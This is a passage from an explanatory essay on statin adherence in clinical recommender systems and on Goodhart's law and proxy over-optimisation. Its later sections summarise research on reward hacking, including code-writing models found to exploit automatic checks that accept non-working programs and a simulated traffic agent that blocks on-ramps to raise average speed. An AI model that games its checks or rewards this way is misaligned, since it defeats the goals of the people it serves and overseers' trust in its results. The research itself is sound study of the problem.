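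These figures probably make British patients look more adherent than they are, because they count prescribed tablets, whether or not anyone swallowed them. UK Biobank also does not record how many tablets a day the doctor intended, so Türkmen and colleagues kept ratios of up to 200% to allow for people on two a day. Someone who should take two a day but requests only half of them scores 100%.

Adherence also declines with time, even after a serious illness. *Long-term statin adherence in patients after hospital discharge* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tracked 185,252 courses of statins that Taiwanese patients began after leaving hospital with newly diagnosed arterial disease, such as a heart attack or stroke. In the first six months, 71% had prescriptions for at least 80% of days. That share fell to 54% by the end of the first year and 42% by the end of the seventh. Only a quarter went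 seven years without a gap of 90 days or more.

Measured adherence also depends on which patients researchers count. In *Newly Started Versus Previously Treated Statin Patients*, Martín-Fernández, González-González and colleagues (2025) found that 83% of established users in the Spanish region of Castilla y León collected enough tablets to cover 80% of the year, compared with 74% of new users. They suggest that familiarity with the drug helps. A simpler explanation is that many of the people who were going to stop had already done so and no longer counted as users. A developer who estimated adherence from everyone currently on a statin would overestimate it for patients about to start one.

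### A model that expects patients to stop

Developers can build a forecast of adherence into the system itself. Mason did this in *Optimal Timing of Statin Initiation for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2009, with a journal version in 2012) to find the age at which a person with diabetes should start a statin, given that they may not keep taking it.

Her model is a Markov decision process, in which someone chooses an action at regular intervals, and the current state and the action determine the chance of each possible next state. Each year from age 40 to 79, Mason's patient can start a statin or wait another year. The decision to start is permanent, although he may later stop taking the pills. His state consists of his total cholesterol, HDL cholesterol and the number of heart attacks and strokes he has had, which makes 576 possible states while he is alive.

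Each year of life earns a reward of $100,000, adjusted for its quality, minus the cost of care. A year in full health is one quality-adjusted life year, and a year after a stroke, for example, counts for less. The best choice at age *t* in state *s* satisfies

*v*ₜ(*s*) = max { *r*(*s*) + 0.97 × Σ *p*ₜ(*s*′ | *s*) *v*ₜ₊₁(*s*′), *μ*ₜ(*s*) }.

The first expression in the braces is the value of waiting, which is this year's reward *r* plus the value of next year's possible states, weighted by their probabilities and discounted by 3%. The second, *μ*, is the total reward the patient can expect from now on if he starts the statin today. An algorithm works backwards from the last age to the first and picks the larger of the two in every state. Adherence affects the decision through *μ*, because a patient who takes fewer pills gets less protection from the statin.

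To estimate adherence, Mason used the pharmacy claims of 12,658 Americans with type 2 diabetes who had started statins. She assigned each patient to one of four adherence states each year and calculated how often patients moved between them. Patients in the highest state had a 74% chance of staying there the following year, while those in the lowest had a 79% chance of staying and only a 2.5% chance of moving straight to the highest.

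| Share of days with medication | Patients in the first year | Patients in the long run | Fall in total cholesterol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 9.1% | 45.8% | 5.2% |
| over 10%, up to 40% | 16.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| over 40%, up to 80% | 25.7% | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| over 80% | 48.7% | 25.4% | 25.2% |

A system that assumed high adherence would predict a fall of 25.2% for everyone. Weighting the four falls by the first-year mix of patients gives

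0.091 × 5.2 + 0.165 × 8.2 + 0.257 × 18.1 + 0.487 × 25.2 ≈ 18.8%.

The same calculation with the long-run mix gives 12.9%, about half of what the system predicted.

The true gap may be wider. Cholesterol fell by 5.2% even in the lowest state, where patients had at most 36 days' supply of the drug in a year, probably too little to explain the fall. Doctors often start a statin after an unusually high reading, and the next reading is then likely to be lower whatever the patient does. Some patients also change their diet. If cholesterol would have fallen by 5.2% in every state without the drug, the statin itself accounts for a fall of 20 percentage points in the highest state but only 7.7 on average in the long run. The system would then overstate the long-run effect by a factor of 2.6. This correction is crude, because Mason did not assign people to take more or fewer pills, and those who took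 the most may have differed in other ways.

In her summary, Mason reports that imperfectly adherent patients should start statins 5 to 7 years later than perfectly adherent ones, but her detailed results vary more. If being on a statin reduces quality of life by 0.3%, men should start at 40, the earliest age in the model, whatever their adherence. For women, imperfect adherence delays the best starting age by 0 to 11 years. If the reduction is 1%, the delay is 0 to 15 years for men and 6 to 14 years for most women, and women at the lowest risk should never start.

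Part of the delay may come from how Mason wrote the reward. In her formula, the loss of quality of life depends on whether a patient has started a statin, regardless of how much of it he takes. The formula therefore still deducts for the inconvenience of taking a pill after a patient has quit, which makes starting early look worse than it is.

The delay makes little difference to health. Mason compared imperfectly adherent patients who started treatment at the best age for them with similar patients who started at the best age for perfect adherers, and found almost the same expected quality-adjusted life years. But perfect adherence added as much as half a quality-adjusted life year from age 40 onwards. She concludes that improving adherence matters more than adjusting the starting age to make up for poor adherence.

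Yet her model could recommend only starting or waiting. A pharmacist's phone call or a cheaper prescription might have recovered some of that half-year, but neither was among the model's options. With an accurate forecast of adherence, a system can account for the benefit patients will lose when it chooses among its options, but it still can't recommend a way to improve adherence unless someone has included one.

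Mason values a quality-adjusted year at $100,000, so half a year would justify spending up to $50,000 per patient on support. That is an upper limit, because it assumes the support makes every patient perfectly adherent for life. Türkmen and colleagues estimated a more modest gain. They followed patients through three successive periods between blood tests and calculated that LDL would have fallen by about 6 percentage points more if each patient had always matched their own best period.

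Mason also tried different objectives with the same adherence data. The best starting ages were earliest when the reward counted only the patient's quality-adjusted years. They were generally about 4 years later when the reward also included costs, and about 15 years later when the only goal was to minimise an insurer's own costs. The choice of objective could therefore change the recommendation more than the difference between perfect and imperfect adherence did in her summary.

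### When adherence changes which drug is best

Poor adherence reduces the benefit of every statin, but it changes which one is best only if patients take some more faithfully than others. The two invented statins from earlier lower LDL by 50% and 35% in someone who takes every pill. If patients take 60% of their pills whichever drug they get, LDL falls by 30% and 21%, and a system that ignored adherence would still have picked the right drug. If they take 45% of their pills on the stronger drug and 75% on the milder one, LDL falls by 22.5% and 26.3%, so the milder drug is better. This happens whenever adherence to the stronger drug is less than 35/50, or 70%, of adherence to the milder one.

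This arithmetic assumes that half the pills give half the effect. Mason's figures suggest that this is roughly right, after allowing for the fall seen in people who took almost nothing. If patients in each of her states were on average at its midpoint, they had medication for 5%, 25%, 60% and 90% of days. A straight line from the lowest state to the highest predicts falls of 9.9% and 18.2% for the two middle states. The observed falls were 8.2% and 18.1%.

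The arithmetic also depends on patients being more likely to give up a stronger statin. In Taiwan, Chen and colleagues found the opposite. Patients who left hospital on atorvastatin or rosuvastatin, the two most potent statins, had 9% lower odds of poor adherence than patients on other statins. They were also 8% less likely to stop at any given time, and their share of days with medication was about 2 percentage points higher. Results did not clearly differ between high and low doses. Several of the researchers worked for Pfizer, which sold atorvastatin as Lipitor, and the records contained no reliable information on side effects. Doctors may also have given the potent drugs to patients more willing to take them. Even so, the result is far from the 30% relative drop in adherence that would reverse the ranking in the example.

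The ranking can still flip for individual patients even if it holds on average. Krentz and colleagues suspected this when smaller doses were associated with larger falls in cholesterol for up to a fifth of their patients. But a developer who simply assumed that patients are less likely to keep taking strong statins, and ranked those statins lower for that reason, would have made the recommendations worse for the average Taiwanese patient.

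A better system would predict adherence for each patient, and researchers could already do this to some extent when Doshi-Velez and Kim published their example. Lucas, Bazemore and colleagues (2017) used the records of 138,731 people in the United States Military Health System who were starting a statin, in *An electronic health record based model predicts statin adherence*. Their model predicted which patients would have the drug for more than 80% of days. When comparing a patient who met that threshold with one who did not, it ranked them correctly about 74% of the time, and 81% when it was also given data on whether patients had collected their first refill.

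Patients with higher predicted adherence had larger falls in cholesterol, but the correlation was only 0.14. The model predicts how well a patient will take the statin his doctor chose. To choose between two statins, a recommender must predict how well he would take each of them, but the records only show how well he took the one he was prescribed.

### When doctors follow only some of the advice

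Doctors can depart from a system's advice too, and this can do more damage than simply diluting it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a decision-maker who follows an algorithm's advice with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what she did before. In their clinical example she is a doctor. What happens in practice is therefore a mixture:

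actual policy = θ × advice + (1 − θ) × old practice.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show, with a five-state example, that following a system's advice only some of the time can produce a worse result than either following it fully or keeping to the old practice.

A patient begins in state 1. The doctor's old practice moves him to state 3, where the reward is 0, and then to state 4, where he stays and the reward is 1 in every period. The algorithm instead recommends a new treatment that moves him to state 2. This gives an extra reward of 0.1 and also leads to state 4, provided that the doctor follows the algorithm's advice in state 2 as well. If she returns to her old practice in state 2, the patient moves to state 5, and the reward is -1 in every period from then on. She has had no reason to learn how to manage the new treatment, because no patient received it under her old practice.

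With a discount factor of 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before. Reaching state 4 after two steps is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.50, and reaching state 5 is worth −0.50. The small bonus in state 2 is worth 0.05. The old practice therefore returns 0.50, and the advice returns 0.55 if the doctor always follows it.

If she follows it with probability θ, the patient can go three ways. With probability 1 − θ he takes the old route and reaches state 4. With probability θ² he takes the new route and reaches state 4. With probability θ(1 − θ) he takes the new route and ends in state 5. Adding the bonus gives an expected return of

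0.05θ + 0.50(1 − θ) + 0.50θ² − 0.50θ(1 − θ) = 0.50 + 0.05θ − θ(1 − θ).

When θ is 0.5, this comes to 0.50 + 0.025 − 0.25 = 0.275, which is half the result expected from the advice and little more than half of what the doctor achieved without it. The advice matches the old practice when 0.05θ = θ(1 − θ), or θ = 0.95, so a doctor who followed it 90% of the time would still do worse than one who had never seen it.

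(The preprint also gives a separate formula for the level of adherence above which the algorithm should recommend the new treatment. At this discount factor the formula gives 0.90, which cannot be right, since the return there is only 0.455. Working backwards through the states gives 0.95 again.)

Departures from advice can also help. In a second version of the case, the doctor's old habit in state 2 leads to a better outcome than the algorithm's recommendation. Following the advice half the time then returns 0.775, more than always following it or never following it. The gain comes from cases where the doctor tries the new treatment and then ignores the algorithm in state 2.

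Grand-Clément and Pauphilet propose including θ when computing the advice. The algorithm then looks for the recommendation that works best after the doctor has ignored some of it. In the first version of the case, it would recommend the old practice to any doctor with θ below 0.95. They prove that advice computed this way never does worse than the old practice, as long as the assumed θ is right. If developers know only a range for θ, they can plan for the lowest value in it.

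The size of the problem depends on what the doctor does when she doesn't follow the recommendation. In another example, with invented rewards, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient whose illness has five levels of severity. The best plan is a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the other three. If the doctor otherwise always gives a low dose, this plan remains the best advice only when she follows it at least 82% of the time. If she otherwise always gives a high dose, 20% is enough. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore advise developers to check how sensitive a system is to adherence before deployment.

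We can apply the same model to patients by treating "takes no pill" as the old practice. A single θ will not reproduce the flipped ranking of the two invented statins, since it shrinks both effects by the same proportion. Reproducing it requires a separate θ for each drug, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet allow in an extension. Estimating these values is harder, because when the advice matches the old practice, nobody can tell from the records whether the doctor followed the advice or would have done the same anyway.

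### Why do people stop?

Whether a system should treat missed pills as a problem to solve depends on why patients miss them. Many blame side effects. The SAMSON trial, which a team at Imperial College London published in 2020, tested whether statins were responsible in 60 people who had given them up because of side effects within two weeks of starting. Each participant received twelve bottles to use in random order, one a month. Four contained atorvastatin, four a placebo, and four were empty. Every day they rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a smartphone.

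The average symptom score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. The symptoms were real, but about 90% of the increase on the statin also appeared on placebo. Six months after the trial, half of the participants, who had by then seen their own results, were back on a statin.

Moving these patients to a weaker statin would not address the cause of their symptoms, although it might still help if it reassured them. Showing them their symptom scores worked better, but a system that only chooses between doses cannot do that. SAMSON was small. It also recruited people whose symptoms had come on unusually quickly, so its results are weaker evidence about someone who develops muscle pain after two years.

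The economists Mark Egan and Tomas Philipson argue that stopping is often reasonable. In *Health Care Adherence and Personalized Medicine* (2014), they accept that doctors know more about how a drug works on average, but say that a patient learns from experience how well it works for him and quits when continuing no longer seems worthwhile. On this view, some patients stop a drug that would have helped them, and others persist too long with one that does little. When Egan and Philipson fitted their model to cholesterol drugs, the loss from persisting too long was over 80% larger than the loss from stopping too soon, even though only 43% of patients were fully adherent.

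This usefully corrects the habit of counting every missed pill as waste, but it fits antidepressants or painkillers better than statins. A patient can see his cholesterol fall in a blood test, but he cannot notice a heart attack that did not happen. He can notice an ache, and SAMSON shows that he may wrongly blame the statin for it. He therefore learns more from experience about a statin's drawbacks than about its benefits, and some of what he concludes about the drawbacks is false.

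Both findings nevertheless point to the same fault in a system that only maximises adherence. Such a system would treat a patient who quits because of a misunderstanding the same way as one who has sensibly decided that a 3% risk does not justify a daily pill.

### The effect of assigning a drug and the effect of taking it

Missed pills also make it harder to measure how well a drug works. In a randomised trial, researchers normally compare everyone assigned to the drug with everyone assigned to the placebo, including people who stopped taking their tablets. This keeps the two groups alike, but it measures the effect of assigning the drug, which understates what the drug does for people who take it.

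Suppose that researchers assign a thousand people to a statin and another thousand to a placebo. In the statin group, 700 people take the drug and 300 never start. At the end, the statin group has had 21 fewer heart attacks. If being assigned to the drug does nothing for people who don't take it, the whole reduction must have occurred among the 700, so the effect of taking the drug is 21/0.7, or 30 fewer heart attacks per thousand people who take it. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation also assumes that nobody in the placebo group gets hold of a statin.)

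A recommendation system needs an estimate based on how many of its own patients will take the drug, and neither figure is quite that. If only 40% of a clinic's patients would take the drug, recommending it to a thousand of them prevents about 12 heart attacks, provided that those who take it respond like the people who took it in the trial. A developer who used the trial's figure of 21 would be assuming that the clinic's patients adhere to treatment as well as the trial's did. The rule that each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cuts major vascular events by 22% partly avoids this problem, because missed pills reduce both the fall in LDL and the benefit.

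Comparing patients who take their pills with patients who don't is no substitute for these calculations. It can mislead because the two groups may differ in ways that affect survival regardless of the drug. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, showed this in 1980. Among men assigned to clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. The gap was similar among men assigned to the placebo, at 15.1% and 28.2%, so the difference in the clofibrate group is not good evidence that the drug worked.

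When patients who take a placebo regularly outlive those who don't, the placebo cannot be the cause. People who take their pills regularly tend to look after themselves in other ways, and people who are becoming seriously ill may stop taking them. Epidemiologists call the resulting distortion healthy-adherer bias. It can affect even outcomes with no obvious link to the drug. In a 2009 Canadian study, patients who kept taking their statins had about a quarter fewer car accidents than those who didn't.

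Türkmen and colleagues' results on later disease need the same caution. Patients with more than 95% of days covered were 22% less likely to develop coronary heart disease than those with less than 50%, and 33% less likely to have an ischaemic stroke. Their LDL on treatment averaged 2.3 millimoles per litre, against 3.2 for the least adherent, who had started about 0.1 higher. That leaves a difference of about 0.8. At 22% fewer major vascular events per millimole per litre, we would expect about 18% fewer events, so the drug could plausibly account for most of the difference in heart disease. It is less likely to explain all of the difference in stroke.

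The most adherent patients also had 20% more cataracts and 30% more iron deficiency anaemia. Türkmen and colleagues suggest that statins may affect how the body handles iron. Alternatively, people who regularly request prescriptions may also see their doctors and have blood tests more often, so their doctors find more disease. A system trained on these records could wrongly attribute to statins both the benefits of careful habits and the extra diagnoses that result from frequent check-ups.

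### Adherence as a proxy

The obvious fix for the cholesterol system is to add adherence to its objective, but adherence is itself hard to observe. Almost every adherence figure comes from prescriptions or refills. Mason describes possession of the medication as "a proxy for adherence", and Martín-Fernández and colleagues assumed that patients took what pharmacies dispensed. A patient who collected his tablets every month but never took them would be recorded as fully adherent in both datasets.

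Refill records can also understate adherence. Until 2013, Taiwan's national insurance rules required doctors to reduce the dose once a patient's cholesterol had reached the target. Chen and colleagues suspect this partly explains the poor adherence they found in the earlier years and in primary care clinics. Some patients may have counted as non-adherent because their doctors had reduced the dose after the treatment worked.

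In the United States, measures of this kind already affect how much insurers are paid. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, rates private health plans from one to five stars and pays bonuses to plans with at least four. Three of the measures used in the rating, one each for statins, diabetes drugs and certain blood pressure drugs, are the share of members who collect enough of their medication to cover at least 80% of days.

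The 80% cut-off creates odd incentives. A plan gets full credit for raising a member from 79% to 80% but none for raising one from 20% to 70%, although Mason's figures suggest that the larger increase would lower the member's cholesterol considerably. The calculation includes only members who have filled a prescription at least twice, so someone who collects one bottle and never returns does not lower the score. A plan that automatically posts 90-day supplies can improve its rating whether or not members take the pills.

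Even a genuine rise in adherence may not improve the patient's condition. In 2018, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues published a trial of 4,078 American patients who had poorly controlled cholesterol, blood pressure or diabetes and were not taking their medication regularly. The researchers randomly assigned medical practices to continue usual care or to offer patients a telephone consultation with a pharmacist, followed by text messages, pillboxes and progress reports depending on each patient's needs. Adherence, measured from pharmacy claims, rose 4.7 percentage points more than under usual care, but the proportion of patients whose disease was under control did not clearly change.

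Choudhry's result does not show that taking the pills is useless. If a statin lowers LDL by 40% in someone who takes all of it, taking an extra 4.7% of the pills should lower it by only about 2 percentage points more, too little to bring many people below a target. Some patients may also have collected more tablets without taking more of them, and others may have needed a different drug. But a system scored on refills would have counted the programme as a success even though patients' cholesterol, blood pressure and blood sugar barely improved.

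## Why can optimising a proxy harder make the result worse?

Choudhry's pharmacists raised adherence but left patients' health almost unchanged. Optimising a proxy can also make the result worse. A system can keep raising its proxy after the goal has stopped improving or started to get worse, which machine learning researchers call over-optimisation.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

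Neither sentence explains why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy is the goal plus some random error, choosing the highest score also favours errors that raise the score. A system that compares ten drugs, each tried in twenty patients, will probably pick one whose patients happened to have low LDL readings that month.

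*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a proxy into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. A system trained on patients who take one or two lipid drugs might learn that each drug lowers risk by a similar proportion and then prescribe five, even though the side effects of five could outweigh the benefit.

In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Niacin, for example, raised HDL without clearly preventing heart attacks. Torcetrapib had a worse result, raising HDL but increasing deaths.

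*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. A clinic that earns a bonus for each patient with controlled LDL can avoid testing its most difficult patients. A patient who wants to avoid a lecture can take his statin only in the weeks before a blood test.

### How much harm can noise do?

Let *G* be the real benefit of a treatment option and *E* the error in measuring it. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is *M* = *G* + *E*, which has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

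The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best of 100 options by proxy scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. How much of that is real? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula, which reduces here to

expected *G* given *M* = *M* × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*E*)) = *M*/2.

The winner therefore delivers a benefit of about 1.77, half its score. This is still much better than picking an option at random, which delivers 0 on average. Searching more options helps further, and the best of 1,000 scores 4.58 and delivers 2.29. Noise of this kind makes the proxy overstate the benefit, but it never makes harder optimisation harmful.

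Optimising a proxy harder can make the result worse when the proxy has rare, very large errors. Suppose one option in a thousand, regardless of merit, has a misplaced decimal point in its records that adds 20 to its score. Any option with this error will beat all those without it.

| Options searched | Winner's score without slips | Winner's real benefit without slips | Winner's real benefit with slips |
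|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

Suppose each option has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a mistakenly high proxy score that puts it ahead of the rest. A search through 100 options will usually include no such error. A search through 1,000 will include at least one about 63% of the time, and the option selected is then little better than a random choice.

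El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more general results of this kind. They keep only the top fraction of options by proxy and calculate what happens to the goal as that fraction shrinks. If the errors are normally distributed, the goal keeps rising. Under a power law, huge errors are still rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. With power-law errors and a goal confined between 0 and 1, the goal rises at first, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been with no selection, because extreme proxy scores come nearly entirely from error. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, however, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

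Optimising a proxy harder can make the result worse even when the proxy is highly correlated with the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed and the correlation is 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half of options can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Most of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results assume that the error is independent of the goal, which often isn't true. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formalisation without that assumption, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang dropped it in one of their simulations. They modelled a recommender system whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards what they are shown. The proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across different versions of the algorithm. Out of 100,000 versions, the best one by the goal scored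 about 56,500 on it, and the best one by the proxy scored 986. They don't regard such a simple model as strong evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that choosing the best version by a proxy can give a poor result even when the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8.

Ordinary noise is the easiest of these problems to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends using Bayes' rule, which means shrinking each score towards the average according to how noisy it is. If every score is equally noisy, this lowers the forecast without changing which option wins. It can change the choice when some options have better evidence than others. A new drug that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 has an expected benefit of 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6. A well-studied drug that scores 1 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected benefit of 1/1.25 = 0.8, so it is the better choice. This correction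 works only if developers know how the errors are distributed, and a developer who assumed normal errors would still have picked the option with the misplaced decimal point.

### What happens when the proxy leaves something out?

A proxy measured without error can still do harm if it omits part of the goal. Let *x* stand for how far a treatment lowers LDL and *y* for how well the patient tolerates it. The goal is *x* + *y*, but the system has data only on *x*. Limited resources require *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1.

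It starts with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, where the goal is 1. As it raises *x* along the limit, tolerability hardly falls at first:

| *x* (LDL lowering) | *y* (tolerability) | *x* + *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last hundredth of LDL lowering reduces tolerability by 0.14. Up to the peak at 0.71, a developer who checked the goal would have seen it improve along with the proxy.

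*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that if a machine optimises a fixed objective that rewards only some of the attributes a person cares about, it can eventually push that person's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The theorem assumes that the person is always better off with more of any attribute, that physical limits force trade-offs between attributes, and that the machine pushes its objective as high as it can go. It also requires the set of states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level to be compact, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.

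In the table, tolerability could not fall below zero, so the patient ended no worse off than he began. If the limit is instead eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, *y* can fall indefinitely. The goal is then highest at *x* = *y* = 0, where it equals 0. Raising *x* to 0.6 lowers the goal to −1.1, and raising *x* by another 0.09 lowers it to −4.4.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds when, for instance, each attribute contributes to the total separately and each further increase in an attribute adds less value for the resources it takes. Health plausibly fits this description. Lowering LDL from 190 to 100 benefits most patients more than lowering it from 60 to 30, and the second reduction may take an extra drug.

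But several of the theorem's other assumptions don't hold in a clinic. The clinic chooses from a short list of drugs with maximum doses, so the optimiser runs out of options long before it reaches a mathematical limit. Many patients can still gain in one respect without losing in another. For example, switching to another statin might lower their LDL and relieve their aches. A doctor can also overrule the optimiser, and a patient can stop taking the pills. That limits the damage from muscle pain, which the patient notices, but not from a silent rise in blood pressure. The theorem fits better if a health system lets software control doses, drug combinations, appointments and the budget together, and judges it on LDL alone.

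In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a related problem, in which a worker divides his effort between several tasks and his employer can measure only some of them well. If putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another, paying more for the measured task draws effort away from the rest, and the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. A clinic that paid doctors for each patient who reached an LDL goal could expect them to spend less time asking about side effects.

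A fixed wage can work because people will do some of each task without a bonus. Weakening an algorithm's incentive doesn't have this effect. If developers divide every reward by ten, the policy with the largest total reward stays the same. They have to add a term to be weighed against the reward, such as a penalty for departing from normal practice.

### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward.

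In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. If the robot is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Leaving something out of a proxy can therefore be harmless, depending on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

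If policies may involve chance, almost no proxy meets this standard. Suppose treatment A scores 1 and treatment C scores 0 on both the true measure and the proxy, while treatment B scores 0.5 on the true measure and 0.8 on the proxy. A policy that gives A to a random 65% of patients and C to the rest scores 0.65 on both measures, so it is better than B but looks worse on the proxy. Every such conflict is avoided only if B's proxy score is exactly 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that on the set of all policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or rate them all equal.

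For a finite list of policies, they prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem and extends the negative result to world models, which are learned predictions of what an action will lead to. The system that assumes patients take every pill has a faulty world model. The theory offers no matching guarantee that a safe imperfect world model exists.

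A clinic's formulary is a finite list, so the theorem guarantees that some safe proxy exists for it, but not that LDL is one. If the list includes torcetrapib, LDL clearly isn't. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. An optimiser may never come across the pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this standard too strict to describe the proxies people use. They start from current practice, which they call the base policy, and count a quantity as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally.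 A system that controlled a few cars and maximised average speed used them to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, but the cars behind the blockage never arrived.

### What experiments show about over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation in language models. Developers often train such models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, and called its score the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

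It rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For the simplest method, in which a model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the kept answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The gold score therefore peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on values of *n* up to 1,000 and found that it still held at 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the fall. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

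Since normally distributed noise alone cannot make the gold score fall, Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then give high scores to answers far longer than any it was trained on. The experiment could not cover cases where the gold score differs from what people want. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

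*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) examines a step towards that kind of behaviour in models that write code. The proxy is an automatic check that can accept a program that doesn't work. Only models above a certain size visibly exploited the check, and only once they could also predict what it would accept. Training models to follow instructions seemed to make them better at predicting the check, while safety behaviour partly kept them from using that ability. A model that doesn't exploit the check may therefore still be able to. These findings come from one environment, so the size threshold may not apply elsewhere.

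*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical result that bears closely on LDL. In its main example, an agent can pass through an intermediate state to reach a valuable one. The valuable state gives a reward of *M*, after which the agent has to spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose a designer mistakenly attaches a reward of *M*/20 to the intermediate state, which matters only as a step towards the valuable one. If a full round trip takes 100 steps, pursuing the real goal earns *M*/100 per step, while staying in the intermediate state forever earns five times as much, so even this small reward is enough to make the agent abandon the real goal.

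Lowering LDL is also only a means of preventing heart attacks. A developer might reward a system for preventing heart attacks and add a small reward for every month a patient's LDL is below 70, so that the system has something to learn from in the meantime. Because heart attacks are rare and the small reward can be earned every month, the monthly rewards could easily make up most of the total.

### When do proxies hold?

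Many proxies work well enough. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and others, who deliberately built flawed rewards for nine settings and found that optimisation led to reward hacking in five but not in the other four.

LDL is a good guide to choosing between statins because there are few options and they all lower LDL in the same way. Outcome trials cover the doses that doctors prescribe, so the system does not have to extrapolate. Side effects are mostly mild, and the laboratory gains nothing from a low reading. LDL could become a poor guide to the same patients' health if any of these conditions changed, for instance if a hospital added a drug that had no outcome trial or paid its staff for low readings.

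Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that developers can neither fully specify what they want nor train a system to satisfy its objective exactly, and that the resulting gap probably lacks the narrow mathematical properties that would keep optimisation harmless. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to make the result worse, they want a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

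This argument is stronger for general-purpose systems than for a drug recommender, whose developers can list every treatment it may choose and check what trials have shown about each. Gao and colleagues predicted where the gold score would peak, but only because they could measure that score. Someone with only the proxy could not make that prediction.

### Remedies that limit the optimiser

The most common remedy is to penalise a system for moving away from known practice. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for one form of this penalty. If *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy, then

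gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy changes which situations arise and what the system does in them. If the policy keeps only half of the cases that used to occur, in their old proportions, χ² is 1, and if it keeps only a fifth, χ² is 4.

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. With χ² = 1, the goal must have improved by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. With χ² = 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the goal may have got worse. If the system does something that never happened under the old practice, χ² is infinite and there is no lower bound.

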